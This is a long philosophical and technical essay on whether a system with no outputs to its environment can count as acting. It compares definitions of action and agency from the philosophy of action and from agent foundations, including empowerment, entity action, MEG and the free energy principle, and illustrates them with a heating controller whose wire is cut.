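# Whether a system without outputs to its environment can be said to act

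## What it means for a system to have no outputs

An agent is something able to act, and an action is an exercise of that ability. Philosophers of action have long asked what separates the things an agent does from the things that happen to it. Researchers in agent foundations, a younger and more mathematical field, ask which systems are agents at all. The usual examples of agents are people, animals or robots whose movements change their surroundings. But some systems have no outputs. They may or may not take in signals, but nothing outside them depends on what happens inside them. Whether anything in such a system can count as acting depends on how action is defined.

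A heating controller reads a thermometer once a minute and is always in one of two settings, "heat" or "off". A cold reading puts it into "heat", a warm reading puts it into "off", and a mild reading leaves it where it was. In "heat" it puts a voltage on a terminal, which is wired to a heater that warms the room. If someone cuts the wire, the controller still switches settings as the temperature changes, and the voltage still comes and goes, but the heater stays cold. The controller still changes state, but so does water when it freezes and thaws, and few people would call that acting.

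Suppose the room next door has a controller of the same make with its wire intact, and the sun happens to warm the first room exactly when the heater warms the second. Both controllers then receive the same readings and go through the same settings in the same order. Someone with a complete record of their internal states could not tell which one had the cut wire.

### Machines, outputs and policies

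The *environment* of a system is everything outside the boundary someone draws around it. Here the boundary runs around the controller's box, so the thermometer, the wire, the heater and the room are all outside. Where a boundary should go is a separate problem. An *input* is a signal that reaches the system from its environment, such as a temperature reading. An *output* is a feature of the system's state that something in the environment depends on, as the heater once depended on the voltage at the terminal.

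In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) describe the inside of such a system mathematically as a *machine*. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the true state of the world is hidden.) A machine consists of a set M of internal states, a set I of possible inputs, and an update rule μ. Given an input i and the current state m, the rule yields a probability distribution μ(i, m) over the next state. For the controller, M is {heat, off} and I is {cold, mild, warm}. Its rule is deterministic, but if the relay failed to close on one cold reading in a hundred, μ(cold, off) would give "heat" a probability of 0.99 and "off" 0.01.

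A *Moore machine*, named after Edward F. Moore's 1956 work, also has a set O of outputs and a function ω that assigns an output to each state. Biehl and Virgo use a stochastic Moore machine, in which the update rule can be random but ω is deterministic. The current state alone determines the output, so a new input can change the output only by first changing the state.

| Current state | Next state after "cold" | Next state after "mild" | Next state after "warm" | Output in the current state |
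|---|---|---|---|---|
| heat | heat | heat | off | terminal live |
| off | heat | off | off | terminal dead |

A *policy* is a rule that gives the system's output for each history of inputs and outputs. If the controller starts in "off" and receives the readings cold, mild, warm, mild, it goes through heat, heat, off, off. The terminal is therefore live after the first mild reading and dead after the second, which a rule based only on the latest reading couldn't describe. Biehl and Virgo use "policy" slightly differently, to mean a rule that leads from beliefs to actions, but a machine can have a policy in the first sense whether or not anyone credits it with beliefs.

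### Three meanings of "no outputs"

Cutting the wire changes no entry in the table. So there must be more than one thing that "no outputs" can mean.

The phrase "no outputs" sometimes describes a model. Biehl and Virgo's plain machine has states, inputs and an update rule, but no output variable. Deleting the last column of the table turns the controller into a machine of this kind. This changes only the model, and the device may still have a terminal that the modeller left out. But if the model is complete, the system has no output on which the environment could depend. A Moore machine whose ω assigns the same output to every state is nearly equivalent, because differences in its state make no difference to its output and so cannot affect the environment.

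After the wire is cut, the output variable still exists, but nothing depends on it. We can test this by holding the weather and everything else outside fixed, swapping "heat" for "off", and checking whether anything outside changes. Before the cut, the swap makes the room and the next readings colder, but after the cut it affects neither. Strictly speaking, then, the voltage stopped being an output when the wire was cut, even though M, I, O, μ and ω did not change. Inspecting the machine alone therefore cannot settle whether it has outputs. If a technician clips a voltmeter to the terminal, the controller has an output again, because the needle's position now depends on the controller's state.

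Engineers might also say that a nearly isolated physical device has "no outputs", though this is never strictly true. Suppose the relay coil carries current in "heat" and none in "off". The box then gives off slightly more warmth in "heat", so the temperature of the air around it depends very slightly on the controller's state. If the box gave off the same warmth in both states, that warmth would not be an output, since nothing outside would vary with the state. One could say that the controller acts by warming the air around its relay, but that answer depends on how relays work and doesn't settle whether a system without outputs can act.

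A *sealed system* is a system without outputs. It may receive inputs, but nothing in its environment depends on its states. A clock running in a box that let no signal in or out would be a sealed system. The puzzle about action concerns both complete models with no output variable and devices with an output variable on which nothing depends. A real box on a wall only approximates these cases, since it leaks, and treating the leaks as zero is an idealisation.

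### Being able to act, acting, and refraining

"Does the controller still do anything?" combines two questions, whether it is still an agent and whether it is now acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. A being can have a capacity without exercising it, as when a pianist is asleep. So a proof that sealed systems never act would not by itself prove that they are not agents.

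Once the wire is cut, it is hard to say whether the controller still has the ability to heat the room. If the wire is spliced, the controller heats the room again without any change inside it. In that sense it kept the ability and lost the means of using it, like a pianist without a piano. This doesn't apply to a device that never had a terminal, because it has no connection to repair.

Georg Henrik von Wright, in the Gifford Archives' *Act and Ability*, adds that an act needs an opportunity. Nobody can open a window that is already open or about to open "of itself", for instance by a spring. By this test, there was no opportunity to warm the sunlit room during those minutes, with or without a wire. The two rooms have the same temperatures, but only the second needed a heater to warm it.

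According to the Gifford Archives' *Norm and Action*, a summary of the lectures from which the chapter comes, von Wright's distinction between action and the ability to act makes forbearance, or refraining, a category of its own, distinct from other non-action. The connected controller roughly illustrates why. In "off" it leaves the terminal dead, and the heater stays cold *because* the terminal is dead, so doing nothing is one of the controller's outputs. The heater beside the cut controller also stays cold in "off", but it would have stayed cold in "heat" as well. A thermostat probably cannot refrain in the full sense, since refraining normally involves an intention, but anything that does refrain must have an output it could have used.

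The same holds for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* observes that someone who is not competing in the Olympics or flying over the moon would find it odd to hear that he was refraining from competing or omitting to fly. It contrasts this with Larry, a lecturer who stays away from his department's holiday party to protest cuts. Larry could have gone, and he expresses his agency by not going, even if he spends the evening asleep. Maria Alvarez and Helen Steward account for such cases by treating agency as a two-way power, to do a thing or not to do it. Von Wright says in another lecture in the Gifford Archives that if a state does not obtain and will not come about without action, the same occasion is an opportunity to bring it about and equally to leave it alone.

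Locke, in *An Essay, Book II, Chapter XXI*, holds that a man is not free when doing something and refraining from it are not equally in his power, "though perhaps the action may be voluntary". He gives an example, quoted in Peped's *Locke's analogy of the locked room*. Someone carries a sleeping man into a room with a person he longs to talk to, and locks the door. The man wakes up, is glad of the company, and stays. Locke thinks nobody will doubt that he stays voluntarily, although he could not have left. If a man can stay willingly in a room with no exit, perhaps he can also refrain from leaving it.

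The man in the locked room is better described as staying willingly than as refraining from leaving, because he prefers to stay but would have stayed even if he had preferred to go. The main reason to think he refrains is that he doesn't know the door is locked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Locke On Freedom* discuss a worry that one cannot will to forbear what one believes impossible anyway, such as jumping over one's house, and point out that the man has no such belief about leaving. His mistaken belief that he can leave may therefore be enough for him to have a real preference about leaving, but it doesn't make him able to leave.

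### Three kinds of answer

The two controllers are alike inside but differ in one wire. Whether that difference affects their ability to act depends on what action requires, and there are three kinds of answer to that question.

Acting may require an effect outside the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a very broad sense of acting, before turning to narrower ones, in which things act on each other whenever they enter into causal relations. Von Wright also requires an agent, and on his account every act of the kind he considers corresponds to a change in the world or the prevention of one. He calls this the act's *result* and uses *consequence* for what the result goes on to cause. The result of opening a window is that the window is open, and a colder room may be a consequence. Somebody whose window stays shut has at most tried to open it. But a terminal going live is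 also a change in the world, and both controllers cause it. To tell them apart, this kind of answer must add that the change has to lie beyond the system's boundary. The connected controller then passes the test and the cut one fails it, whatever else an agent might need.

Action may instead require only the right internal causes. The standard theory in philosophy counts an event as an intentional action if the right mental states, such as desires, beliefs and intentions, cause it in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates "in the right way" with a case from Donald Davidson, the theory's main architect. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and this desire unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. The desire caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. Davidson took actions to be bodily movements, so his theory also requires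 an overt event. A purely internal answer drops that requirement and counts a suitable event inside the system as an action if suitable states inside the system cause it. Most people would deny that a thermostat has desires or intentions, but on this answer the wire is irrelevant, so either both controllers act or neither does.

The remaining possibility is that acting is a matter of interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Daniel Dennett the view that it is appropriate to ascribe mental states and agency to a thing when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. This view leaves open what counts as the behaviour of a controller whose only visible sign is a voltage that no heater receives. Biehl and Virgo ask instead whether someone can assign beliefs and goals to a machine's internal states in a way that fits how those states change. They note that even a machine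 without outputs can be consistently interpreted as modelling its own influence on a world it cannot affect. Their criterion depends only on the machine, so any interpretation that is consistent for the connected controller is also consistent for the one with the cut wire.

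## Definitions of action that require an effect on the environment

The most direct way to distinguish the connected controller from the disconnected one is to include an effect on the environment in the definition of action. Several definitions do this, but they differ on what kind of effect is needed. Some require an actual effect, others only a possible one, and some count only effects that the system can sense or has a goal about. These differences seldom matter for a robot or a bacterium, but they can decide whether a sealed system counts as an agent.

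### Being a source of activity

Whenever two things interact, each changes the other. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti) gives the example of a river that gradually erodes the rocks along its banks. In a loose sense the river is acting on the rocks, so most definitions of agency require more than interaction.

In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed three conditions for a minimal agent, which need not have mental states. Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia summarise them in *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*. The system must be an entity distinguishable from its environment (*individuality*), be an active source of activity and interaction in that environment (*interactional asymmetry*), and actively regulate its interactions according to internal goals or norms (*normativity*). According to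 Barzegar and colleagues, bacteria meet these conditions.

The clock in its sealed box can have individuality. But nothing in its environment depends on it, so it is not a source of activity there and lacks interactional asymmetry. It also lacks normativity, since it has no interactions to regulate.

Sealed systems with inputs are harder to classify. A camera in a box might have a shutter behind the opening that closes whenever the light is strong enough to damage the sensor. Nothing outside depends on whether the shutter is open. Yet the camera regulates its interaction with the environment by controlling how much light gets through, and it does so according to something like an internal norm. Aguilera and colleagues also describe interactional asymmetry more loosely, as the agent's active modulation of its interaction with the environment. The camera arguably meets that description, though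 it is not a source of activity *in* its environment. So interactional asymmetry excludes every sealed system only if it requires effects on the environment.

One reason to require an effect on the environment comes from the embodied view of cognition favoured by Aguilera and colleagues, on which an agent must both organise itself as an individual and maintain a flexible coupling with its surroundings through sensing and moving. They illustrate this with a model of three noisy two-valued units: a sensor S, a motor M and an environment E. Each unit influences the next in a loop from E to S to M and back to E, and an extra link from M to S lets the agent modulate what it senses. They then compute how integrated each part of the system is, meaning roughly how much information would be lost by cutting it in two. When the extra link is strong, S and M form a tight unit that is practically unaffected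 by E. When it is weak, only the whole loop forms a unit. At a strength of about 1.1, the most integrated unit shifts back and forth between the S–M pair and the whole loop, and they take this shifting as the mark of agency. On this view, an agent opens and closes loops that run through its environment. A system without outputs has no such loop, because it lacks the link from M to E.

Barzegar and colleagues define an agent without reference to goals, as an information-processing system that models its environment in a way "geared towards successive interaction". They state that even an extremely complex system is not an agent if it doesn't interact with its surroundings. The clock is therefore not an agent. The camera is a less clear case, because it could sort the light it receives into categories and use them to process the next burst of light. But if interaction always changes both sides,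 as with the river and the rocks, the camera is not an agent either.

### Counting actions and measuring control

Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, start from two random processes, a system's memory and its environment, which influence each other step by step. They don't decide in advance which events are actions. They group together all the memory states that have an identical influence on the environment and call each group an action. Two memory states m and m* belong to the same action if

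p(e′ | m, e) = p(e′ | m*, e)

for every current environment state e and every next environment state e′. The mirror image of this rule gives the system's perceptions, which are groups of environment states with an identical influence on its memory.

The connected controller has two actions, because the room is more likely to be warmer a minute later if the controller is in "heat" than if it is in "off". If it also counted the minutes since it last switched, it would have many more memory states but still only two actions, as long as the count did not affect the heater. The connected controller has three perceptions, because "cold" and "mild" lead to different settings when it is in "off", and "mild" and "warm" lead to different settings when it is in "heat".

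Cutting the wire makes the probability of each next state of the room the same whether the controller is in "heat" or "off". The two settings then satisfy the equation and count as one action, though the controller still has three perceptions. The same applies to any system without outputs, however many internal states it has. Its environment's next state doesn't depend on m, so every pair of memory states satisfies the equation, and the system has exactly one action, with no alternative to choose.

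A system can have only one action and still affect its environment. A boulder shades the grass behind it, but it has only one action if no change inside it alters the shade. The definition counts only the differences that a system's states make, so the difference made by the boulder's presence doesn't count.

The definition is otherwise permissive. Biehl and Polani don't require actions to be purposeful, so even the slight warmth of a relay coil would give a real box with a cut wire two actions. A perfectly sealed system therefore has only one action even under an undemanding standard. The same paper also defines *entity action*, which requires only a kind of independence from the environment.

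Counting actions doesn't show how much control they give. *Empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures this in bits. An introduction to the idea, *Empowerment* (2013), defines it as the capacity of the channel from a system's actuators to its own sensors at a later time. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) gives the original formula as

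empowerment = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Oₙ)

where A₁, …, Aₙ is a sequence of n actions and Oₙ is the observation that directly follows it. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the observation. The maximum runs over all probability distributions from which the actions could come.

Suppose a system has four outputs, and each always leads to a different sensor reading. If the system picks among them with equal probability, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about the next reading, and knowing the output removes all of it, so the mutual information is 2 bits. No other distribution gives more, because four possible readings can carry at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With two outputs, the maximum would be 1 bit without noise and about 0.53 bits if the reading were wrong one time in ten. In a sealed system, the output does not change the probabilities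 of the next reading, so knowing the output removes no uncertainty under any distribution, and the maximum is 0. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) likewise puts empowerment at zero bits when actions do nothing.

The sunlit room shows why the formula doesn't just use the outputs the system happens to produce. The sun warmed the air exactly when the disconnected controller's terminal was live, so a record of voltages and temperatures would show a perfect correlation. If someone chose the voltages at random, the correlation would vanish.

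Some newer versions of empowerment allow the system to react to what it observes along the way, which could reintroduce the misleading correlation. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version that avoids this. At each step, it counts only the information the actions so far provide about the current state beyond what the earlier states already provide. With four actions and three steps, the total is at most 6 bits. If a sealed system chooses its outputs based on those earlier states, the amount counted at every step is zero, because the outputs add no information about the current state.

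Empowerment measures the influence a system could have, whether or not the system uses it. If the connected controller stays in "off" through a mild week, it still has positive empowerment, because switching to "heat" would have raised the readings. On a hot day, when the reading would be "warm" with or without the heater, its empowerment is zero, which fits von Wright's view that nobody has an opportunity to bring about what is already the case. The cut controller has zero empowerment in any weather.

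A system can have zero empowerment without being sealed. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) points out that influence adds to an agent's empowerment only insofar as the agent can observe it. If the controller's wire led to a heater in a distant building, the controller would have two actions in Biehl and Polani's sense but zero empowerment. The camera is sealed but can have positive empowerment, because opening or closing its shutter changes what the sensor behind it registers. The channel from shutter to sensor can carry up to 1 bit, although nothing outside the box changes. Empowerment is zero for every sealed system only if the definition requires the channel to run through the environment.

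### What the system would do if the wire worked

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. An ordinary thermostat is not an agent either, because it would go on switching as before if someone changed the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent, since designers who knew about the change would have built the thermostat differently. Neither of the two controllers is an agent by this definition, so the wire does not affect how they are classified.

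An adaptive controller, by contrast, records what follows each setting and favours whichever has brought the room closer to 20 degrees. It learns to switch on when the room is cold if it is wired to a heater, and when the room is hot if it is wired to a cooler. This controller is an agent under the definition. If someone cuts its wire, it no longer influences the room, but it would still adapt if its outputs had an effect. This leaves open whether the disconnected controller is also an agent under the *formal* definition.

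Kenton and colleagues build a causal model with two layers. The lower layer contains variables for what happens on a given occasion. In their example, a mouse on ice heads left or right (D), ends up on the left or right (X), and gets some cheese or doesn't (U). The upper layer contains a *mechanism* for each of these variables, which fixes how it depends on its causes. The mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule. The mechanism of X is the slipperiness of the ice. The mouse ends up where it was heading with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The mechanism of U is the location of the cheese, which is on the right with probability q = 0.9. Given these probabilities, the mouse should head right. If p fell below 0.5, it should head left, and a mouse with enough trials to notice the change would change its rule.

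D counts as a decision if its mechanism responds to changes in the mechanism of some other variable W, provided that two further things hold:

1. The response persists even when an experimenter stops everything directly downstream of W from depending on W. This shows that the agent cares about W for its own sake.
2. The response disappears when the experimenter stops everything directly downstream of D from depending on D. This shows that the decision rule responds because of what D brings about.

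When p is 0.5, the mouse is equally likely to end up left or right whichever way it heads, so its choice has no influence on the cheese. D still counts as a decision, because the procedure requires a response under only one of the settings that the mechanisms could take, such as p = 0.75. A system with no actual influence can therefore satisfy the definition, as long as it could have influence under some setting that the experimenter can bring about. If splicing the wire is one of the available settings, the adaptive controller remains an agent while its wire is cut.

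A system fails the test if it is sealed under every setting, so that nothing in the model could ever depend on D. The experimenter then has no downstream effects to remove, so no response can disappear when they are removed, and the procedure classes D as a chance variable, like the weather. The system must also be able to find out that the world has changed. An adaptive controller with a thermometer could discover that its wire works again, but a clock in a closed box could not, and the clock has no way to adapt unless we include the clockmaker. The same system can also be classified differently in different models, depending on which variables they include.

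The definition is about being an agent, and one can be an agent without acting. A pianist without a piano, for example, would still play differently if the keys ran the other way. The definition can therefore include the adaptive controller with a cut wire and exclude the plain controller that is actually heating a room. It leaves open whether the adaptive controller acts when it switches to "heat" with its wire cut, or only shows what it would do.

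### Goals that a decision cannot reach

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) tie goals to prediction, as Dennett does. They measure how well a goal explains a system's decisions by how much better one can predict them if one supposes the system pursues that goal than if one guesses at random.

A utility function represents the goal by giving each outcome a number. Different policies attain different levels of expected utility. For each attainable level, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that reaches it while being as random as possible in every other respect. The result is a family of predictions about how an agent with this goal would behave, from clumsy to perfect. The score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, belongs to whichever member π* of the family predicts the real policy best:

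MEG = max E[ Σ ( log π*(D | what D depends on) − log (1/k) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions, k is the number of options in each, and E is the average over the system's real behaviour. The paper's example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and heads towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, and a random guess has −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

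MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is zero if the decision has no causal path to anything the utility function depends on. In that case, every policy attains the same expected utility. The most random of these policies chooses uniformly at random, so it predicts the decision no better than chance. By the same reasoning, a mouse on ice with p = 0.5 has an MEG of zero with respect to the cheese, although Kenton and colleagues count its choice as a decision.

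In an experiment in the same paper, an agent had to reach a goal region in a grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a cliff along the top row and a wind that sometimes blew it one square further up than intended. As MacDermott and colleagues made the goal easier by widening the region from one square to four, the best policy's score for reaching it fell, because more policies did well and success was weaker evidence of a deliberate attempt. A sealed system is the extreme case for any goal that concerns the outside world, because every policy does equally well and success is no evidence of a deliberate attempt.

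This makes MEG stricter than the idea of Dennett's that inspired it. The two controllers follow the same table, so if a neighbour predicts the connected one by thinking "it is trying to keep the room from getting cold", the same thought will predict the disconnected one just as well. But MEG's predictions come from policies that would actually promote the goal, so MEG can be positive for the connected controller and must be zero for the disconnected one. A system that switches to "heat" in the mistaken belief that this warms the room does not score higher for having that belief.

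The theorem, however, also allows goals that concern variables inside the system, such as the controller's own settings. Suppose the readings are only ever "cold" or "warm", each half of the time. If the goal concerns the setting alone, the controller scores zero, because a fixed preference for "heat" or for "off" predicts its switching no better than chance. If the goal also concerns the reading before the setting, it can give one point for "heat" after "cold" or "off" after "warm" and none otherwise. The controller earns the point every time and scores 0.69, as much as the perfect mouse, whether or not the wire is cut.

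MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for goal-directedness towards its own actions if the class of utility functions is rich enough. Such a score therefore means little, and they avoid this trivial result by choosing targets that exclude the policy's actions.

But some internal goals are less trivial. Suppose a sealed box contains a processor, a block of metal and a fan, with a regulator that runs the fan to carry heat from the processor to the metal. The regulator's decisions affect the processor's temperature, but the temperature is not itself a decision. The regulator can therefore have a positive MEG score for keeping the processor cool, even though its decisions affect nothing outside the box. One may reply that the regulator is the real agent and the processor is part of *its* environment, so the agent does have outputs. MEG is compatible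 with both descriptions, because it requires a causal path from decision to goal whether or not that path leaves the box.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), which criticises MEG, concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether by observing behaviour or probing internal states. The cut controller partly supports this, since its score is 0 or 0.69 depending on the target. MacDermott and colleagues themselves say that MEG measures the evidence that a set of variables provides, and that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. They also note that philosophers commonly, but not universally, share their starting point that pursuing a goal means having a particular causal effect on the environment.

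### Inference without active states

The free energy principle, which began as a theory of brain function and was later extended to physical systems in general, describes certain systems as if they were drawing inferences about their surroundings. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) calls such a system a *particle*, whatever its size, and divides it into internal, sensory and active states. The sensory and active states form its boundary. External states can affect the internal ones only through this boundary, and internal states can affect the external ones only through active states. The paper calls a particle *active* if it has active states and *inert* if it doesn't.

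An inert particle is not quite a sealed system, because in the equations its sensory states can still influence external states, as the casing of a box might warm the surrounding air. But its internal states cannot influence its sensory states, so nothing that happens inside affects the outside. If we count the sensory states as part of the environment, the internal states alone form a sealed system.

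According to Friston and colleagues, an inert particle can make inferences without acting if each most likely course of its internal states corresponds to a probability distribution over what is going on outside, given what its sensory states have registered. The internal states can then be read as holding a belief and updating it. The resulting equations are those of a Bayesian filter, a generalisation of the methods engineers use to estimate a changing quantity from noisy measurements. An observatory does something similar when it tracks a comet, which doesn't require moving the comet.

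Friston and colleagues add that nobody outside an inert particle, such as the interior of a black hole, could observe whether it performs this inference. They argue that this blocks panpsychism, the view that mind is everywhere, because any claims about what exists or what knows can then concern only active particles. But the inference could be unobservable without being absent, and their own equations describe it. Recording the internal states with an instrument wouldn't help, because something outside would then depend on them and the particle would no longer be inert.

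The cut controller is hard to classify. Its terminal voltage depends on its internal state, as an active state would, but nothing outside depends on the voltage. The general equations specify which influences are allowed, not which ones occur. A modeller who reads them literally can therefore call the voltage an active state with no effect, which makes the controller active, or an internal state, which makes it inert. Only calling it an internal state fits the idea that what an inert particle infers cannot be seen from outside.

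*Strange* particles come closest to what most people mean by agents. In a strange particle, random fluctuations are negligible and the active states don't directly influence the internal ones. The particle can therefore learn about its own actions only through their effects on its senses, and its internal states hold beliefs about those actions as well as about the outside world. Friston and colleagues describe a fish that seems to search for food. They suggest that, from the fish's point of view, the water is carrying it along and delivering food to its mouth.

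For Friston and colleagues, no sealed system can be strange in this sense, because strange particles are active by definition. Mathematically, a strange particle's belief has to match the actual probability of its active states given its sensory states, and that probability does not exist without active states. Biehl and Virgo also allow a system to have beliefs about its own actions, but they do not require the actions to exist. They interpret a machine without outputs as modelling its own influence.

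### What a cut wire changes

When the wire is cut, the connected controller goes from two actions to one and its empowerment falls to zero, though nothing inside it has changed. That may be tolerable for a thermostat. But consider a planning machine that compares options for an hour before it settles on a setting. If someone cuts its cable after 59 minutes, the machine still goes through the last minute exactly as it would have otherwise. It seems wrong that whether it acted should depend on a cut made outside it.

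Defenders of these definitions can reply that action is a relation between a system and its environment. A woman becomes a widow when her husband dies, even if nothing in her changes, and her widowhood is real although it is not located inside her. For Biehl and Polani, actions are only groupings of a system's states by their influence on the environment, so one couldn't find them by examining the system alone. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* treats empowerment as a property of the interface between agent and environment. Barzegar and colleagues hold that an agent is always part of a larger system and cannot be completely separate from its environment.

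This reply works well for actions that we name by their results. Someone who turns the key of a car with a dead battery hasn't started the car, because of something outside him, but he has still turned the key. The widow example shows that some properties can change without any inner change, but it doesn't show that acting is one of them. Von Wright's distinction between doing a thing and trying to do it suggests that at least part of acting doesn't depend on success.

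Accepting the reply also has a drawback. Definitions that count only actual effects treat an hour of planning by a sealed machine and an hour of evaporation in a sealed puddle alike, because both systems have exactly one action and no control over anything outside. Kenton and colleagues can distinguish them, because the planner might choose differently if it learned that someone had repaired the cable to work another way, and the puddle would not. But this distinction relies on effects the planner doesn't have, so if the cable could never be repaired, they would have to treat the planner and the puddle alike.

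## Definitions of action that require only independence from the environment

The grouping rule that gives every sealed system exactly one action appears early in Biehl and Polani's paper. The definition they later propose, *entity action*, doesn't require the system to affect its environment, only that the environment not fully determine what the system does next. Sealed systems can easily meet this condition, and some meet it only because they are sealed.

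### Acting in a world with fixed laws

Philosophers often distinguish actions from other events by saying that the agent makes them happen. Biehl and Polani can't use this idea, because they study worlds in which fixed rules give the probability of every variable's next value. Nothing in such a world can make anything happen beyond what the rules already bring about. An individual in it is just a pattern, a set of values that certain variables take at certain times, like a glider crossing the grid in the Game of Life. Biehl and Polani call the patterns that count as individuals *entities*, and a separate criterion determines which patterns these are.

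These definitions identify actions by their unpredictability. We don't call a sunrise an action, because we understand its mechanism. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, adds the example of lightning, which people took for an act of Zeus until science explained it. He believes that if we could keep track of everything in a brain, its workings would look to us like an apple falling. Defining actions as events that no observer inside the world could predict keeps the definition from depending on how clever the observer is.

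An entity x acts between time t and time t+1 if there is an entity y such that:

1. y occurs in a different history of the same world, and that history has a probability above zero.
2. At time t, x and y occupy the same variables.
3. At time t, everything outside x and y is the same in both histories.
4. At time t+1, x and y differ.

Any observer outside x is part of its environment. If the environments match at time t, the observer is in the same state in both histories and cannot tell whether it is facing x or y. If the observer once saw a difference between them, it must have forgotten. It therefore could not have foreseen the difference at t+1. The conditions are symmetrical, so if x acts, y also acts in its own history.

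The definition places no condition on what happens to the environment afterwards. Biehl calls it deliberately weak and points out that the whole future of the environment may be unaffected when x and y differ only in the values of their variables. Entities can also differ in which variables they occupy, as when one pattern spreads to a new cell and another stays put. But a system in a box with a fixed boundary can act only by changing or keeping the values of its variables. Biehl mentions that the definition could also require a change in the environment, which would bring it closer to definitions that require an effect.

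### A memory that acts by staying the same

Suppose a sealed box contains a one-bit memory that keeps its value, 0 or 1, forever and has no inputs or outputs. Biehl and Polani don't discuss this device, but their conditions are easy to apply to it.

Suppose a random process inside the box sets the memory's starting value to 0 or 1 with equal probability and leaves no trace outside. The memory then has two possible histories, 0, 0, 0, … and 1, 1, 1, …. If it holds 1, then at every step there is another possible history in which the surroundings are exactly the same but the memory holds 0 and its next state is 0. This meets all four conditions, so the memory counts as acting at every step, even though it only keeps its value.

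Suppose the manufacturer sets every memory to 1. No possible history contains a 0, so there is no y to compare with, and the memory never acts. Two memories of the same design could both hold 1 for a year, and one would act at every step while the other never acted.

Biehl analyses a system similar to the memory that starts in a random state. His world consists of two bits that never change and never influence each other, so each bit belongs to the other's environment. All four starting combinations are equally likely, which gives four possible histories. He finds actions in this world and says this is unsurprising given such a weak definition.

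### Non-heteronomy and self-determination

For a system with a fixed boundary, one can measure how far the environment leaves its next state open. If E is the environment's current state and M′ the system's next state, the measure is the conditional entropy

H(M′ | E) = − Σ p(e) Σ p(m′ | e) log₂ p(m′ | e)

The measure is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the system's next state for someone who knows the environment's current state. Biehl and Polani show that it is above zero exactly when the system acts at that time in at least one possible history. If two possible histories share the same current environment state but lead to different next states of the system, knowing the environment's state leaves some uncertainty. If no two histories do this, the environment's state determines the system's next state and the uncertainty is zero. With n possible next states, the measure is at most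 log₂ n.

The measure comes from *Autonomy* (Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues, 2008). It captures *non-heteronomy*, which means not being determined by the environment. The memory with a random start scores 1 bit, and the memory that always starts at 1 scores 0. If the random process produced 1 nine times out of ten, the score would be about 0.47 bits. Action, however, does not come in degrees. A memory with a one-in-a-million chance of starting at 0 scores only about 0.00002 bits, but it still acts at every step.

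Non-heteronomy is not enough for autonomy. A sealed randomiser that picks 0 or 1 afresh at every step also scores 1 bit, although nothing about it determines what it does next. According to Biehl, the full measure of autonomy therefore has a further component, *self-determination*, which is the degree to which the system's current state determines its next one. Bertschinger and colleagues start from the mutual information between consecutive states of the system, given the history of the environment. If we use only the environment's current state for simplicity, this is

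I(M′; M | E) = H(M′ | E) − H(M′ | M, E)

The second term is the uncertainty that remains when one also knows the system's own current state M. For the randomiser it is 1 bit, so its autonomy is 1 − 1 = 0. For the memory with a random start it is 0, so its autonomy is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, the most a one-bit system can have. The bare memory's high score is probably not a coincidence, since Bertschinger (2009), in a research report also called *Autonomy*, describes a close relationship between autonomy and memory.

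Whether a system counts as acting can depend on how much of the environment's past is taken into account. When the reading is "mild", the heating controller with the cut wire stays in the setting that the last "cold" or "warm" reading put it in. The current reading doesn't determine that setting, so the controller counts as acting, provided the room keeps no trace of the earlier reading. But the setting is only a delayed response to that earlier reading. If all the readings since a known starting state have to match, histories that lead to different settings no longer count as having the same environment, and the controller never acts. Biehl and Polani say that their definition is easy to extend to require the same environment over several steps.

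### Why an output can end an action

Bertschinger and colleagues say that their first measure works well when the system cannot influence the environment, as long as the two don't interact synergetically. Synergy arises when the system and the environment jointly determine the next state but neither alone predicts much of it. The one-bit memory involves no such synergy. Problems with the measure arise when a system has outputs.

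Suppose someone connects the memory with the random start to a lamp, which is lit one step after the memory holds 1 and dark one step after it holds 0. From the second step on, anyone who sees the lamp knows what the memory will hold next. No two possible histories then have the same environment but different next states, so under this definition the memory stops acting. Under the definitions that require an effect on the environment, adding the lamp instead increases the memory's possible actions from one to two.

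Bertschinger and colleagues recognize this problem with their measure. When a system fully controls its environment, they recommend leaving the environment out and using I(M′; M), the information that the system's current state alone gives about its next one. The memory with the lamp then scores 1 bit again. But a bit that merely copies a wall switch also scores 1 bit if someone set the switch at random long ago and nobody has touched it since, even though that bit depends entirely on its environment.

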